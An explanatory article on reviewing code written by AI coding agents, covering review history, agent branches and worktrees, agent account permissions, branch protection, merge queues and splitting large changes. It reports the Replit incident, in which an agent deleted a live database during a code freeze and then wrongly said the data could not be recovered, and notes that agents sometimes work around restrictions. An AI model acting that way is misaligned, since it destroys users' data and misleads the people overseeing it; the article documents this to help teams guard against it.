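# Human review of AI-generated code before merging

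## How a code change reaches the main branch and what review is for

In code review, someone other than the person submitting a change to a program reads it, usually before it joins the code that the whole team shares. Many software companies and open-source projects, perhaps most, do this in some form. Until recently, the person who submitted a change had nearly always written it too. This is less often true now that people use coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run commands and submit code changes with little or no step-by-step direction. People mostly review the agents' work using procedures that programmers built for reviewing each other.

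### The life of one change

Suppose an online shop accepts discount codes after they have expired, and a developer wants to fix this. The shop's code is kept in a repository, which holds the project's files and the history of every edit. The team builds and releases its software from one shared version of that code, the main branch. The developer creates her own branch, which starts as a copy of the main branch, and edits the code there so that her mistakes affect nobody else. GitHub, a service that hosts repositories, describes the next steps in a short guide called *GitHub flow*. Other hosts differ mostly in terminology.

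A developer edits the code and saves her work in commits, which are recorded sets of edits, each with a message explaining them. GitHub advises developers to make each commit isolated and complete, so that if she renames a variable in one commit and adds tests in another, she can later undo the renaming and keep the tests.

When the fix is ready, she opens a pull request, a proposed change that stays separate from the main branch and has a page for discussion and approval. (Meta calls this a diff. Elsewhere, "diff" usually means the display of added and removed lines that reviewers read.) Opening it makes her the author, the person who submits the change and is responsible for it. She summarizes what the change does and what problem it solves, and links the bug report.

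Automatic checks usually run before a person reads a proposed change. Continuous integration, or CI, builds and tests every change. Static analysis inspects the code for known faults without running it. Some teams add an AI reviewer, a language model that reads the change and comments on, approves or rejects it. The code review chapter of *Software Engineering at Google* describes checks that can send a change back to its author before the reviewer receives an email about it.

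A colleague then reads the diff and comments on particular lines. The author changes the code or defends it, with any new commits appearing on the same page, and this repeats until the reviewer approves. Google divides that approval into three parts. Another engineer confirms that the code does what the author claims and that other people can understand it. A code owner, a person or team who must approve changes to certain files, agrees that the change belongs there. Someone the company has trained and certified in the programming language confirms that the code follows the language's conventions. One reviewer usually covers all three, and an author who owns the files and is certified in the language needs someone else only for the first.

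To prevent authors from skipping these steps, teams make the main branch a protected branch, which means the hosting service blocks changes to it unless set conditions are met, such as an approval and passing tests. Once they are met, the author can merge the change, or add it to the main branch, which Meta calls landing. If a colleague has edited the same lines in the meantime, the author has to reconcile the two versions first. Customers see the fix only after a release, when the team builds the software from the main branch and puts it into use.

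Sometimes the fix is wrong. It might also reject codes on their last valid day, and the team might learn of this from angry customers. A fault in running software that is serious enough for the team to record and investigate is called a production incident. Often the quickest remedy is to revert, or undo, the merged change. Google's developers can prepare a revert in seconds because it only restores a known state, though it still goes through review. Google reports that other developers start relying on new code very soon after it arrives, so removing it can break their work. Small changes are easier to revert.

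### What review was meant to do

In *Modern Code Review* (2018), Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues interviewed the early employee who had introduced code review at Google. That employee's main aim was to force developers to write code that other developers could understand, at a time when the company was moving from quick prototypes to code that had to last. Finding bugs, the more obvious purpose of review, was welcome but secondary.

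*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) reports how 873 programmers at Microsoft ranked their reasons for reviewing code in a survey. Finding defects was the top reason for 44% of them and code improvement for 39%. Improvement here covers readability, consistency and the removal of dead code, but not correctness. Far fewer put spreading knowledge (8%), keeping the team aware of changes (9%) or sharing ownership of the code (6%) first, although all but one of the developers whom the researchers interviewed brought up learning unprompted.

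Bacchelli and Bird then sorted 570 review comments from 200 discussion threads by hand. Code improvements made up 29% of the comments. Defects made up 14%, the fourth-largest of nine categories. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 concerned logical slips such as a wrong condition, and five concerned security.

The 14% figure has two limitations. It doesn't measure the worth of the comments, and one comment that prevents a loss of data outweighs many about variable names. The sample also included only threads with at least two comments, so it missed every case in which a reviewer pointed out a bug and the author fixed it without replying. But the interviews were consistent with the figure, as some developers complained that reviewers focused on formatting because it was easy. A small survey at Google was consistent with it too. Sadowski and colleagues asked engineers about a change that a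 colleague had recently reviewed, and two of the 44 who answered said that the comments had found a bug. All 44 still considered code review at Google valuable.

Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers catch so few deep defects because they often don't understand the change well enough. The programmers they surveyed rated finding defects as the purpose of review that demands the most understanding, well above code improvement. Of the respondents, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that people who know the files give different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper. To understand a change better, reviewers read the description, ran the code, sent emails, and in 20% to 40% of cases talked to the author in person. Much of the old process depended on having someone nearby who had written the code and could explain the reasons for it.

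The benefits to the team are harder to measure. Google's logs show that review exposes developers to noticeably more files than they edit, and that people in their first year receive more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues. Sadowski and colleagues take the difference in comments as evidence that review teaches, which is plausible, though newcomers may also just make more mistakes. Managers at Microsoft also wanted review to spread responsibility for the code, so that nobody could change it secretly, and one wanted it to produce "backup developers" for areas that only one or two experts understood.

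The official list of purposes has barely changed since. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) names defect detection, code improvement, knowledge transfer, team awareness and shared ownership. In *What are code reviews even for?*, the developer-productivity researcher Houck (2026) argues that fully automated review would start to look inevitable if review had only ever been about finding defects. A machine that finds more bugs than a colleague does would still leave the colleague unfamiliar with the code.

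### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Formal review began as a meeting. Fagan's 1976 paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described a procedure that IBM was using. A moderator gathered the code's designer, its programmer and a tester, and each studied the material alone. Then they met, and a reader paraphrased the code aloud, covering every branch at least once, while the group looked for errors and the moderator noted them. They were not supposed to look for solutions in the meeting. Sessions stopped at two hours because teams found fewer errors after that. On a 4,439-line program at the insurer Aetna, inspections of the design and the code caught 82% of all the errors found up to six months into use. But the meetings were time-consuming, since at Fagan's rate of 150 lines an hour for systems code, four people would spend nearly 27 hours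 between them inspecting a thousand lines, not counting preparation or repairs.

Later studies suggested that the meeting was the weak part of an inspection. One that Bacchelli and Bird cite found that scheduling alone wasted 20% of the time an inspection took from start to finish. CIO's *Rethinking software development, testing and inspection* recounts a Bell Laboratories experiment in which Adam Porter varied the size of the inspection team and found that adding reviewers beyond two did not increase the number of significant defects found. According to IfSQ's *Code Inspection Boosts Productivity*, a study of 13 reviews at AT&T found that people caught about 90% of the defects while preparing and only 10% in the meeting. Fagan had observed the opposite, and 13 reviews is a small sample, so the question probably remained open. But if most of the value comes from one person reading alone,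 teams lose little by dropping the meeting. Open-source projects had never held such meetings. Until the late 2000s, most of the large ones sent changes to mailing lists or issue trackers, where members replied in their own time. Review tools such as Microsoft's CodeFlow, Google's Critique and GitHub's pull requests then put the diff, the discussion and the decision in one place.

Light review of this sort worked because changes were small and people wrote them slowly. In Google's logs from 2014 to 2016, the median change was 24 lines long, about ten minutes' reading at Fagan's pace. It had one reviewer and completed the whole process in under four hours. The median developer wrote about three changes a week and reviewed four, and the median time spent reviewing was 2.6 hours a week. In *Agentic Code Review*, the engineer Osmani (2026) calls this balance "a happy accident of relative speed".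 Experienced engineers reviewed code faster than their junior colleagues wrote it, so nobody had to plan for reviewing to keep up.

### What a coding agent changes

Google has long had people review machine-generated changes, such as the same edit made in thousands of places. It asks these reviewers to flag only problems specific to their own code, because other engineers have already reviewed the process that generates the edits. That shortcut seems unlikely to work for a coding agent. An agent works out each change afresh from a request in ordinary language, so a reviewer who was happy with its last change has learned only a little about the next.

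The author's position changes more. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) defines coding agents as systems that can carry out the same actions as a human developer once someone has described the task. The person who submits an agent's code is still its author and is still responsible for it. Google's book says authors should be prepared to explain why they did things in certain ways, which used to be easy, but an author who used an agent may never have known the reasons. One developer told Newman and colleagues about asking authors why they had done something and hearing that the AI had done it and they had left it that way. Reviewers at Microsoft once resorted to walking to a colleague's desk for an explanation, but that doesn't help if the colleague has only the diff to go by. The author may also paste the reviewer's comments straight into a prompt instead of learning from them.

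Reviewers can also receive much more code at once. Osmani describes agents producing a thousand lines of often solid code in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph. At Fagan's rate, reading those lines would take nearly seven hours. The audit gap is the difference between the code a team merges and the code someone has examined as thoroughly as the team's rules assume.

How much of this applies to a given change depends on how the developer used the AI. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six levels of autonomy by what the system may do without permission and what a person must still approve. Three broader categories are enough for a reviewer: autocomplete, an agent working beside a developer, and an agent that submits a pull request by itself.

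Autocomplete suggests the next few words or lines as the developer types. In an example from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a developer types the first line of a function, `add_two_numbers(a, b)`, and the tool suggests `return a + b`. The developer accepts or rejects each suggestion before it enters the file. She may accept suggestions too readily, but she has seen every line and decided where it goes, so a reviewer can reasonably question her about it as her own work.

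An agent working beside a developer takes on a larger request, such as making the shop refuse expired codes. It reads the repository, edits several files, runs the tests and corrects its own errors while she follows along in her editor. GitHub calls its version "agent mode". Depending on the settings, she approves each set of edits or only the riskier commands. She still creates the branch, writes the description and opens the pull request. How well she understands the result depends on how closely she watched, which a reviewer can't tell from the diff.

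Some agents can write code and submit a pull request without anyone watching. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a developer assigning a bug report to the agent, much as she would to a colleague. The agent then works in a temporary environment for up to 59 minutes, makes its changes on a branch and can open the pull request. A team can also have the agent start on a schedule or whenever someone files a report, so it may make a change that no person specifically requested. At this level in Jha and colleagues' scheme, a person approves only the finished outcome. The reviewer is the first person to see the code unless whoever assigned the task reads the branch first.

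The tool's name doesn't show which of these took place. Jha and colleagues point out that their levels describe a way of using an agent, and that the same product may require approval for every edit one day and run unattended in the cloud another. Often the tool isn't named. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), which compares pull requests made with and without agents, has to infer an agent's involvement from the traces the agent left, so it describes its comparison group as primarily, rather than exclusively, human-authored.

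## Keeping an agent's work on a separate branch

Developers have long worked on branches, mostly to stay out of each other's way. Coding agents add to the reasons for doing so.

A bad change is easy to discard when it is on a separate branch. If an agent misunderstands a request about expired discount codes and rewrites half the checkout, the developer can delete the branch and the main branch is unchanged. Undoing the same work after a merge is harder because colleagues may already have built on it. Since nobody spent days writing the rejected version, the developer can also start the task again with a better description instead of repairing the result.

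A separate branch also keeps the main branch fit to release while the agent works. Agents often leave code broken partway through a task, for example after changing a function but before changing the code that calls it.

Several agents can work at once if each has its own branch, and many projects already work this way. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Karthik (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests in 2,807 repositories. In 40.2% of the repositories, some agent pull requests overlapped in time, and these overlapping requests made up 79.4% of the total.

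A separate branch also gives the reviewer a definite point at which to decide what to do with the agent's work. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections*, a training page about GitHub's cloud agent, lists the options when the agent finishes: create a pull request, review the changes, ask for updates or discard the work. If the agent edited the main branch directly, the reviewer would have to judge every edit as it happened, and colleagues might copy bad edits before the reviewer got to them.

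### A branch and a folder for each agent

Two agents on separate branches can still interfere with each other if they share a folder. Git, the program most teams use to record versions of their code, normally shows one branch at a time in a project's folder, so when one agent switches branches, the files change for the other agent too. Git's worktree feature addresses this by letting one repository have several folders, each showing a different branch.

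Anthropic documents how to do this with its coding agent, Claude Code. A developer who types `claude --worktree discount-fix` gets a new folder and a new branch, `worktree-discount-fix`, and the agent works there. Running the same command with another name in a second terminal window starts a second agent. By default, the new branch starts from the main branch on the shared server, so the developer's unfinished local work doesn't end up in the agent's pull request.

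The new folder contains only the files that Git tracks, so the developer or the agent has to install the project's dependencies again. It also lacks files that teams deliberately keep out of Git, including the `.env` file, which often holds passwords. Claude Code can copy these files if the developer lists them, but she should check what is in them first. If `.env` holds a database's address and password, every agent that gets a copy can use that database.

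When a session ends, Claude Code checks the folder for unsaved work and new commits. If it finds any, it asks the developer whether to keep or remove the folder. Removing it also deletes the branch and all the work.

Claude Code also stops an agent in a worktree from using its editing tools on the developer's main folder or running Git commands there. These checks don't track which files a shell command writes, so Anthropic leaves that to the tool's permission and sandbox settings. If a developer tells Claude Code to stop asking before it runs a certain command, that approval usually applies in every other worktree of the repository, and it remains in force after she deletes the worktree where she gave it.

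### What the agent's account may do

An agent needs an account on the hosting service to push (upload) commits. If it uses the developer's login, it can do whatever the developer can, which may include merging. A separate account with narrow permissions limits the damage the agent can do and shows which commits came from it.

GitHub lets its cloud agent push to only one branch, usually a new one whose name begins with `copilot/`. The agent can't approve or merge a pull request, or mark its own draft as ready for review. Only people with write access to the repository can give it tasks. GitHub hides everyone else's comments from the agent, which makes it harder for a stranger to give it hidden instructions.

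But that one branch may belong to a person. GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026) announced that mentioning the agent in an existing pull request now makes it push to that pull request's branch. Before March 2026, the agent opened a second pull request on top of the first, and developers can still ask for this. The new default is quicker, but it mixes the agent's commits with the author's, so she can no longer discard only the agent's commits by deleting a branch.

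By default, GitHub also waits to run CI on the agent's code until someone with write access clicks a button to allow it. This reverses the usual order, in which automatic checks run before a person reads the code. Running the tests means running the agent's code, and GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* warns that CI jobs may have access to sensitive secrets. It tells reviewers to watch especially for edits to the files that define those jobs.

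Waiting for approval to run Actions workflows slows the agent down. Administrators have been able to turn off this requirement since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), but it remains on by default. The agent can run tests in its own environment before it pushes, so a team whose CI holds powerful credentials probably loses little by keeping the requirement.

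If a GitHub repository requires one approval, the person who gave the agent its task can't supply it, and a colleague has to approve the change. Otherwise people could avoid the rule against approving their own work by having an agent write it. If the repository doesn't require approvals, a person still has to merge the agent's change, but apparently that can be the person who asked for it.

GitLab gets a similar result by limiting the agent's permissions. Its *Composite identity* describes a login that combines the agent's account with that of the person who started it. The agent gets whichever of the two roles has fewer permissions. A junior developer therefore can't use the agent to get into a project that is closed to her, and the agent never has more than GitLab's Developer role, even when a senior developer starts it.

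GitLab also names the person behind the agent as the author of the agent's pull request, which GitLab calls a merge request. GitLab's *Composite Identity*, a guide for programmers, explains that this keeps the person from approving the agent's work, because GitLab by default stops authors from approving their own pull requests.

Scheduled runs are an exception. No person starts them, so GitLab names the agent's account as the author, and only that account's role limits what the agent can do. The developer who wrote the schedule and its instructions could then presumably approve the result.

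### Rules on the main branch

GitHub says that its agent is subject to protected-branch rules "just like human developers". By default, however, a new rule only blocks deleting the branch and making forced pushes, which can overwrite its history, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. An administrator has to turn on the other settings.

| Setting | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Require a pull request (no direct pushes) | A person or agent adds code to the main branch without giving anyone a chance to read it |
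| Require approvals | An author merges a change that nobody else has looked at |
| Require approval from code owners | Someone who doesn't know the payment code approves a change to it |
| Require passing checks | Someone merges code that fails its tests |
| Require branches to be up to date | A change passes against last week's main branch and breaks today's |
| Cancel approvals when new commits change the diff | Code that arrives after the approval merges unread |
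| Require another person's approval of the latest push | The last person to edit the change merges those edits on the strength of older approvals |
| Require resolved conversations | The author merges while a reviewer's objection is still open |
| Require signed commits | Someone submits commits under another person's name |
| Block forced pushes | Someone erases commits that colleagues have built on |
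| Require a merge queue | Two changes pass separately and break the main branch together |

Teams that want a model could start with the UK Health Security Agency's *Branch protection rules*, which makes most of these settings mandatory and forbids bypassing the required pull request. It recommends signed commits and leaves code owners optional, but code owners seem more important where agents work. GitHub advises teams to assign owners to the files that configure its agent, so that nobody can change the agent's standing instructions on the protected branch without a particular team's approval.

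GitHub accepts a required check that was skipped as well as one that succeeded, so if a team's CI skips the tests for certain files, changes to those files can merge untested.

An approval can easily become outdated when commits are added after it. Suppose a reviewer approves the discount-code fix at noon. An hour later a test fails, the author asks the agent to repair it, and the agent pushes three more commits. Unless the team has chosen to cancel approvals when new commits arrive, the noon approval still counts and the three commits merge unread. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that an attacker could use the same gap to add dangerous code just before the merge. Agents make accidental unreviewed merges more common, since requesting a last-minute fix now takes one comment.

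Canceling approvals can make reviewers approve work again after they thought they had finished with it. GitHub cancels approvals whenever the diff changes, which can also happen when a related change merges or the author brings in the latest main branch.

GitHub offers a milder setting that keeps old approvals as long as someone other than the last person to push approves the latest version. It recommends canceling old approvals instead if a team worries that people will add unapproved content to approved pull requests. The milder setting is also harder to reason about with agents, because the last account to push may be the agent's, and the developer who asked for those commits may then qualify as the other person who can approve them.

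Another gap is that, by default, GitHub's rules don't apply to administrators or to anyone whose role allows bypassing them, though a setting can extend the rules to these people. If an administrator runs an agent on her laptop under her own login, the agent is exempt too.

GitLab also lets teams exempt service accounts. *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies* describes how chosen accounts can skip approval and push directly to protected branches, for jobs such as automatic version updates. Some exemptions are reasonable, especially for emergencies, and GitLab records their use. But a team that exempts a coding agent's account gives up review of everything that account pushes. Agents sometimes work around restrictions to finish a task, so the rules should be set on the hosting service, where the agent's account has no permission to change them.

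### Changes that pass alone and break together

Two good changes can still break the main branch. Suppose the shop's code has a function, `discount_for(code)`, which returns 10 for the code SAVE10, meaning 10%. One agent changes the function to return 0.10, because the rest of the shop stores rates as fractions, and corrects the checkout to match. On another branch, a second agent adds a line to the confirmation email that tells customers how much they saved. It multiplies the price by the discount and divides by 100. For an order of 50 dollars, the results are:

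| Version of the code | Discount at checkout | Saving reported in the email |
|---|---|---|
| Main branch | 50 × 10 ÷ 100 = 5 dollars | No such line yet |
| Checkout change alone | 50 × 0.10 = 5 dollars | No such line yet |
| Email change alone | 50 × 10 ÷ 100 = 5 dollars | 50 × 10 ÷ 100 = 5 dollars |
| Both changes | 50 × 0.10 = 5 dollars | 50 × 0.10 ÷ 100 = 5 cents |

Both branches pass their tests, and a careful reviewer could approve either. The agents edited different files, so Git combines the changes without reporting a conflict. Customers then receive emails saying they saved five cents.

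Researchers have mostly counted textual conflicts, which Git detects when two changes edit the same or neighboring lines. Karthik replayed the merges of 747 overlapping pairs of agent pull requests, one pair per repository. The two changes conflicted in 41.7% of pairs from different agents, and significantly less often in pairs from the same agent. The 41.7% comes from at most 122 repositories, because few projects had pairs from different agents. *AgenticFlict* (2026), a dataset covering five coding agents, also records only textual conflicts. These are hard to miss because someone has to resolve them before merging. It is unclear how often agents' changes break each other without a textual conflict.

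Requiring branches to be up to date would catch the email bug. After the checkout change merges, the email branch is out of date, so its author has to bring in the new main branch and run the tests again. The test that checks for a saving of 5 dollars gets 5 cents and fails. But every merge makes every other open branch out of date. If ten changes are ready at once and the tests take 20 minutes, the first can merge immediately and the other nine have to merge one at a time, which takes three hours.

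A merge queue tests the same combinations without making authors take turns. GitLab's *Merge trains* gives the example of changes A, B and C joining the queue in that order. GitLab tests the main branch with A, with A and B, and with all three in parallel, running up to 20 tests at a time by default. If they all pass, the changes merge in order, so the ten changes above would take about 20 minutes. If B fails, GitLab removes it, lets A continue and tests C again without B. GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* describes almost the same procedure, with a temporary branch for each combination. At the shop, the checkout change would merge and the email change would leave the queue for its author to fix.

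Each failure restarts the tests for every change behind it, so a queue full of unreliable changes loses much of its speed. The queue also catches only faults that the tests cover. If the email agent had written a test that supplied its own discount of 10 instead of calling the real function, the test would have passed in every combination of changes. Reviewers might also have missed the fault, because they read each change separately.

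Queues also have limits. By default, anyone with permission to merge can bypass GitLab's queue. A new comment doesn't stop a change already in that queue, even if the team requires resolved conversations, so a reviewer who spots a problem late has to have the change removed. GitHub offers its queue only for public repositories that belong to an organization and private ones on its Enterprise Cloud plan, according to *Merging a pull request with a merge queue*. Smaller companies may have to rely on the up-to-date rule instead. At the other extreme, Anthropic (2026) outgrew Git and replaced it with its own system.

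Branches that stay open for a long time make these problems worse. Tests that an agent ran last Monday only show how its change worked with last Monday's code, and a reviewer's approval from that day has the same limit. Abandoned branches accumulate because agents take little effort to start, and Claude Code's automatic clean-up doesn't remove worktrees that still hold work. When an agent's branch has fallen far behind, deleting it and running the task again from the current main branch is often simpler than reconciling the two, an option that was rarely attractive when a person had written the code.

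### What a branch does not protect

A branch isolates an agent's edits to the code, but the commands the agent runs while making those edits take effect immediately. If a command deletes customer records or sends an email, deleting the branch won't restore the records or recall the email. Teams limit such damage with a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, network addresses and credentials a program can reach.

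GitHub's cloud agent has both kinds of isolation. On GitHub's own machines, each session that uses its CI service gets a fresh virtual machine, and a firewall restricts the agent's internet access. During its sessions, the agent can't access passwords that the team stores for CI unless the team also supplies them to the agent. An agent in a worktree on a developer's laptop is much less isolated unless the developer turns on a sandbox. GitHub's desktop app can run agents in GitHub's cloud sandboxes or in worktrees.

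In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database holding records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody should change the running system. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

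According to SaaStr, the agent's instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters, but Replit's system had no way to enforce a freeze. SaaStr thinks the biggest problem was that development work and the live app shared one database, which the agent could access directly. Lemkin's team had assumed there were two. The agent said it had panicked, but that is weak evidence of the cause, especially since the agent was also wrong about the recovery.

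A separate branch would have protected the app's code but not the data. The agent deleted the records by running a command, so there was no diff for a reviewer to reject.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". He announced that Replit would automatically separate the development and live databases, improve recovery and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to a development database and the published app to a separate one, so work in progress doesn't directly change live data.

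A sandbox keeps an agent's code away from the real database during development, but the code can still change that database once the team releases it. For example, an agent might write a script that deletes old customer records when the new version starts. After the release, the script runs on the real records, so a person's best chance to stop it is while reading the pull request.

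## Preparing an agent's change for a reviewer

When an agent finishes a task, its branch may contain hundreds of lines that nobody has read. If the author opens a pull request at that point, the reviewer has to work out what the agent did and then judge whether to merge it. The author can do the first job faster because she knows what she asked for.

Before asking for a review, a developer should read the agent's whole diff, remove anything she didn't ask for, and split what remains if it is too much to read in one sitting. She should then write down what the change is meant to do and which decisions it contains, and show that it works. She should be able to explain every part of it. Developers in a survey at Microsoft rated this kind of self-review before submission as the most helpful practice.

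### What the reviewer can't see in the diff

Ogenrwot (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 merged agent pull requests with 5,081 from people and found that the agents' descriptions generally match the code. But a description that only says what the code does repeats what the reviewer could read in the diff. For the discount-code fix, an agent might write that it added a date check to the checkout and two tests. The reviewer also needs to know that codes should expire at midnight in the shop's time zone, that the author left gift cards alone on purpose, and that nobody has tested the check on a day when the clocks change.

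Agents also make decisions nobody asked for. If some old codes have no expiry date, the agent has to treat them as either valid forever or already expired, and it may not mention which it chose. The author should look for such choices, settle them herself and list them for the reviewer.

Vague descriptions hurt authors too. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience, and 64.9% said that a vague or generic AI-written description makes them postpone or skip a pull request. This was the most commonly chosen reason on the survey's list.

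The right evidence depends on the change. For a bug fix, it could be a test that fails on the main branch and passes on the new one. Reviewers in the survey also asked for measurements when a change is meant to speed something up, screenshots when it alters a page, and a plan for undoing it when it affects a database.

If the author can't explain some part of the code, she can ask the agent, but she should check the answer against the code because the agent may give a plausible but wrong explanation. It is often quicker to have the agent rewrite that part more simply, or to delete it and see whether anything breaks.

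### Do large changes fare worse?

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) covers the same 33,596 agent pull requests that Karthik searched for conflicts. They come from five agents working in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, and 71% were merged. The unmerged ones were only slightly more likely to be larger. In a random pair of one merged and one unmerged pull request, counting ties as half, the unmerged one has more changed lines about 58% of the time and more changed files 55% of the time. Failed checks separate the two groups slightly better, as the unmerged one has more of them 62% of the time.

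Size matters even less in the team's statistical model, which also includes failed checks and review activity. In that model, another thousand lines lowers the odds of merging by about 0.3%, while each additional failed check lowers them by about 15%. The figure for lines is probably too low for changes of ordinary size, because a few very large pull requests could distort it.

Nachuma and Zibran, in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), also found that larger agent changes merge less often, even after allowing for which agent wrote them and how much reviewers engaged. Adding tests or making more revisions had no significant association with merging. In *The Dose Makes the Agent*, presented at the research conference MSR 2026, Destefanis and colleagues treated the size of a change like the dose of a drug and related it to merging and to friction during review. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing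 Beyond the Change*, reports that their study found larger changes were less likely to merge for every agent.

None of this proves that splitting a given change would get it accepted, because acceptance also varies with the type of task. In Ehsani and colleagues' data, 84% of documentation changes merged but only 55% of performance changes did. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's Codex may get its changes merged quickly partly because people give it simpler, better-defined tasks.

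A merge is also often weak evidence of what a reviewer thought. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests merged within six minutes of opening. Merged agent pull requests that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that the same account submitted and merged the change in 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of merged human ones. In many of the merges in these studies, developers were probably accepting their own agents' work.

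Ehsani and colleagues also read a sample of 600 rejected pull requests to find out what went wrong. Of these, 38 had disappeared, and the researchers sorted the other 562 by main reason:

| Main reason for rejection | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| Closed with no meaningful human involvement | 228 |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 |
| Failed builds or tests | 99 |
| Unwanted feature or excessive change | 24 |
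| Incorrect code | 19 |
| Incomplete code | 15 |
| Other reasons | 35 |

Reviewers rarely reached the point of finding errors in the code. An author could have prevented many of the duplicate pull requests by searching the open ones first, and many of the failures by running the tests. One maintainer explicitly commented on size: "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs".

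The better argument for small changes is that large ones take a long time to read. At Fagan's rate, a 900-line change takes six hours, or three of IBM's inspection sessions. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 51% of reviewers said they postpone or skip very large AI-written changes that nobody has split up.

Changes seem to be growing anyway. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, reports in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* that the median pull request at the companies it tracks grew from 44 lines to 72 between July 2025 and June 2026. In *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI*, Brodzinski expects the growth to continue as agents take on larger tasks, because teams enjoy the speed immediately and only later have to deal with the defects they overlooked.

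### Splitting a 900-line change

Suppose the shop keeps its discount codes' expiry dates in a settings file, and a developer asks an agent to let staff set them on a web page instead. The agent produces 900 changed lines, which fall into five parts:

| Part | Lines | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Reformatting of files the agent opened along the way | 180 | Nothing, because the author removes it |
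| Replacing three copies of the discount calculation with one function | 260 | Does the shop behave exactly as before? |
| A database field for each code's last valid day, and a script that copies in the old dates | 90 | Are the dates right, and can the team undo the script? |
| A new expiry check at checkout | 140 | Does the shop refuse codes at the right moment? |
| The page where staff set the dates | 230 | Does it work, and can only staff use it? |

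Each of the remaining parts can be its own pull request, merged in the order shown, and the shop keeps working after each merge. The largest takes under two hours to read at Fagan's rate. A reviewer who sees the 260-line part alone can also check one claim, that nothing changes for customers. In the original diff, a reviewer could easily mistake a small change to the calculation for part of the new feature.

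But splitting a change can hide a fault in how two parts work together. Suppose the script stores a last valid day of December 31 as midnight at the start of that day, and the new check refuses a code once the stored time has passed. If one person reviews the database change and another reviews the checkout, each part looks reasonable to its reviewer, but together they refuse every code throughout its last valid day. The check's tests miss this if they use 11:59 p.m. as the expiry time.

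The database and checkout parts depend on the same assumption about what the stored time means, so the author should keep them together. The combined change is 230 lines, which is still manageable. She should also link the three remaining pull requests, describe the overall plan in each, and add a test to the last one that sets a date on the staff page and uses the code at noon that day. Having one person review all three would help.

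Splitting a change moves more of the relevant code out of the reviewer's view, and reviewers already need to know about code outside the change. Farrag examined 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests and found that 6.5% named an existing file, function or other item outside the change, such as a function the agent could have reused. The true share is probably higher, since the automatic method found only about 59% of such references.

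Yoshioka and colleagues recommend giving the agent smaller tasks from the start, which is usually easier than dividing a large change later. If the large change already exists, the agent can divide it, and the author can then compare the last new branch with the original. They should differ only in the reformatting she removed and the test she added.

### Saying that an agent wrote it

Some teams and projects ask authors to disclose their use of AI. A reviewer who knows that an agent wrote the code can look for particular faults. Reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey mentioned calls to functions that don't exist, tests that pass whatever the code does, and clean-looking code that fails in unusual cases. One reviewer asks authors which parts they edited by hand, to decide where to focus.

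The amount of AI involvement is hard to label. A developer might plan a change with a chatbot, have an agent write it, rewrite half of it herself and accept autocomplete suggestions along the way. A yes-or-no label puts her work in the same category as a change that nobody read. A percentage would require a record of who wrote each line, and it still wouldn't show whether she understands the code.

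Labels also become less informative as AI use spreads. An engineer on Microsoft's .NET team wrote that, judging from conversations with colleagues, pull requests made without significant help from AI are now a minority there. If most changes carry the same label, it can't help a reviewer choose between them. Some reviewers don't want labels at all. Rahman and colleagues classified answers about effort from 128 people, 22 of whom stressed that review should depend on the code's quality and ownership, whatever tool the author used.

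Reviewers mostly have to trust submitters to disclose their use of an agent. Ghaleb, in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026), trained a program to identify which of five agents had submitted a pull request, and it scored 97.2% on a measure that combines missed and mistaken identifications. Finding an agent's code in a pull request that a person submitted as her own is harder, and Ghaleb leaves validating that use to future work.

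Rahman and colleagues call disclosure alone "too weak". They want authors to state what the AI generated, what a person revised, which checks that person ran, what remains uncertain and who will maintain the code. This seems much more useful than a label, and most of it would also improve a pull request written without AI.

### How open-source projects ration attention

A company can tell its employees to prepare their changes properly, but an open-source project often receives changes from strangers. Its maintainers, who decide what gets merged, may be volunteers who never asked for the work. An agent lets a stranger produce a plausible change in minutes, but reading it still takes the maintainers' time.

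Many projects have responded with rules. Hora and Robbes, whose work Rahman and colleagues summarize, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required disclosure and 74% required human involvement. In a later analysis of 281 policies, the most common countermeasure was closing pull requests aggressively. Reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey proposed other limits, including a cap on each person's open AI-written pull requests, a requirement to discuss an idea before submitting code and, from one reviewer, a ban on unsolicited pull requests.

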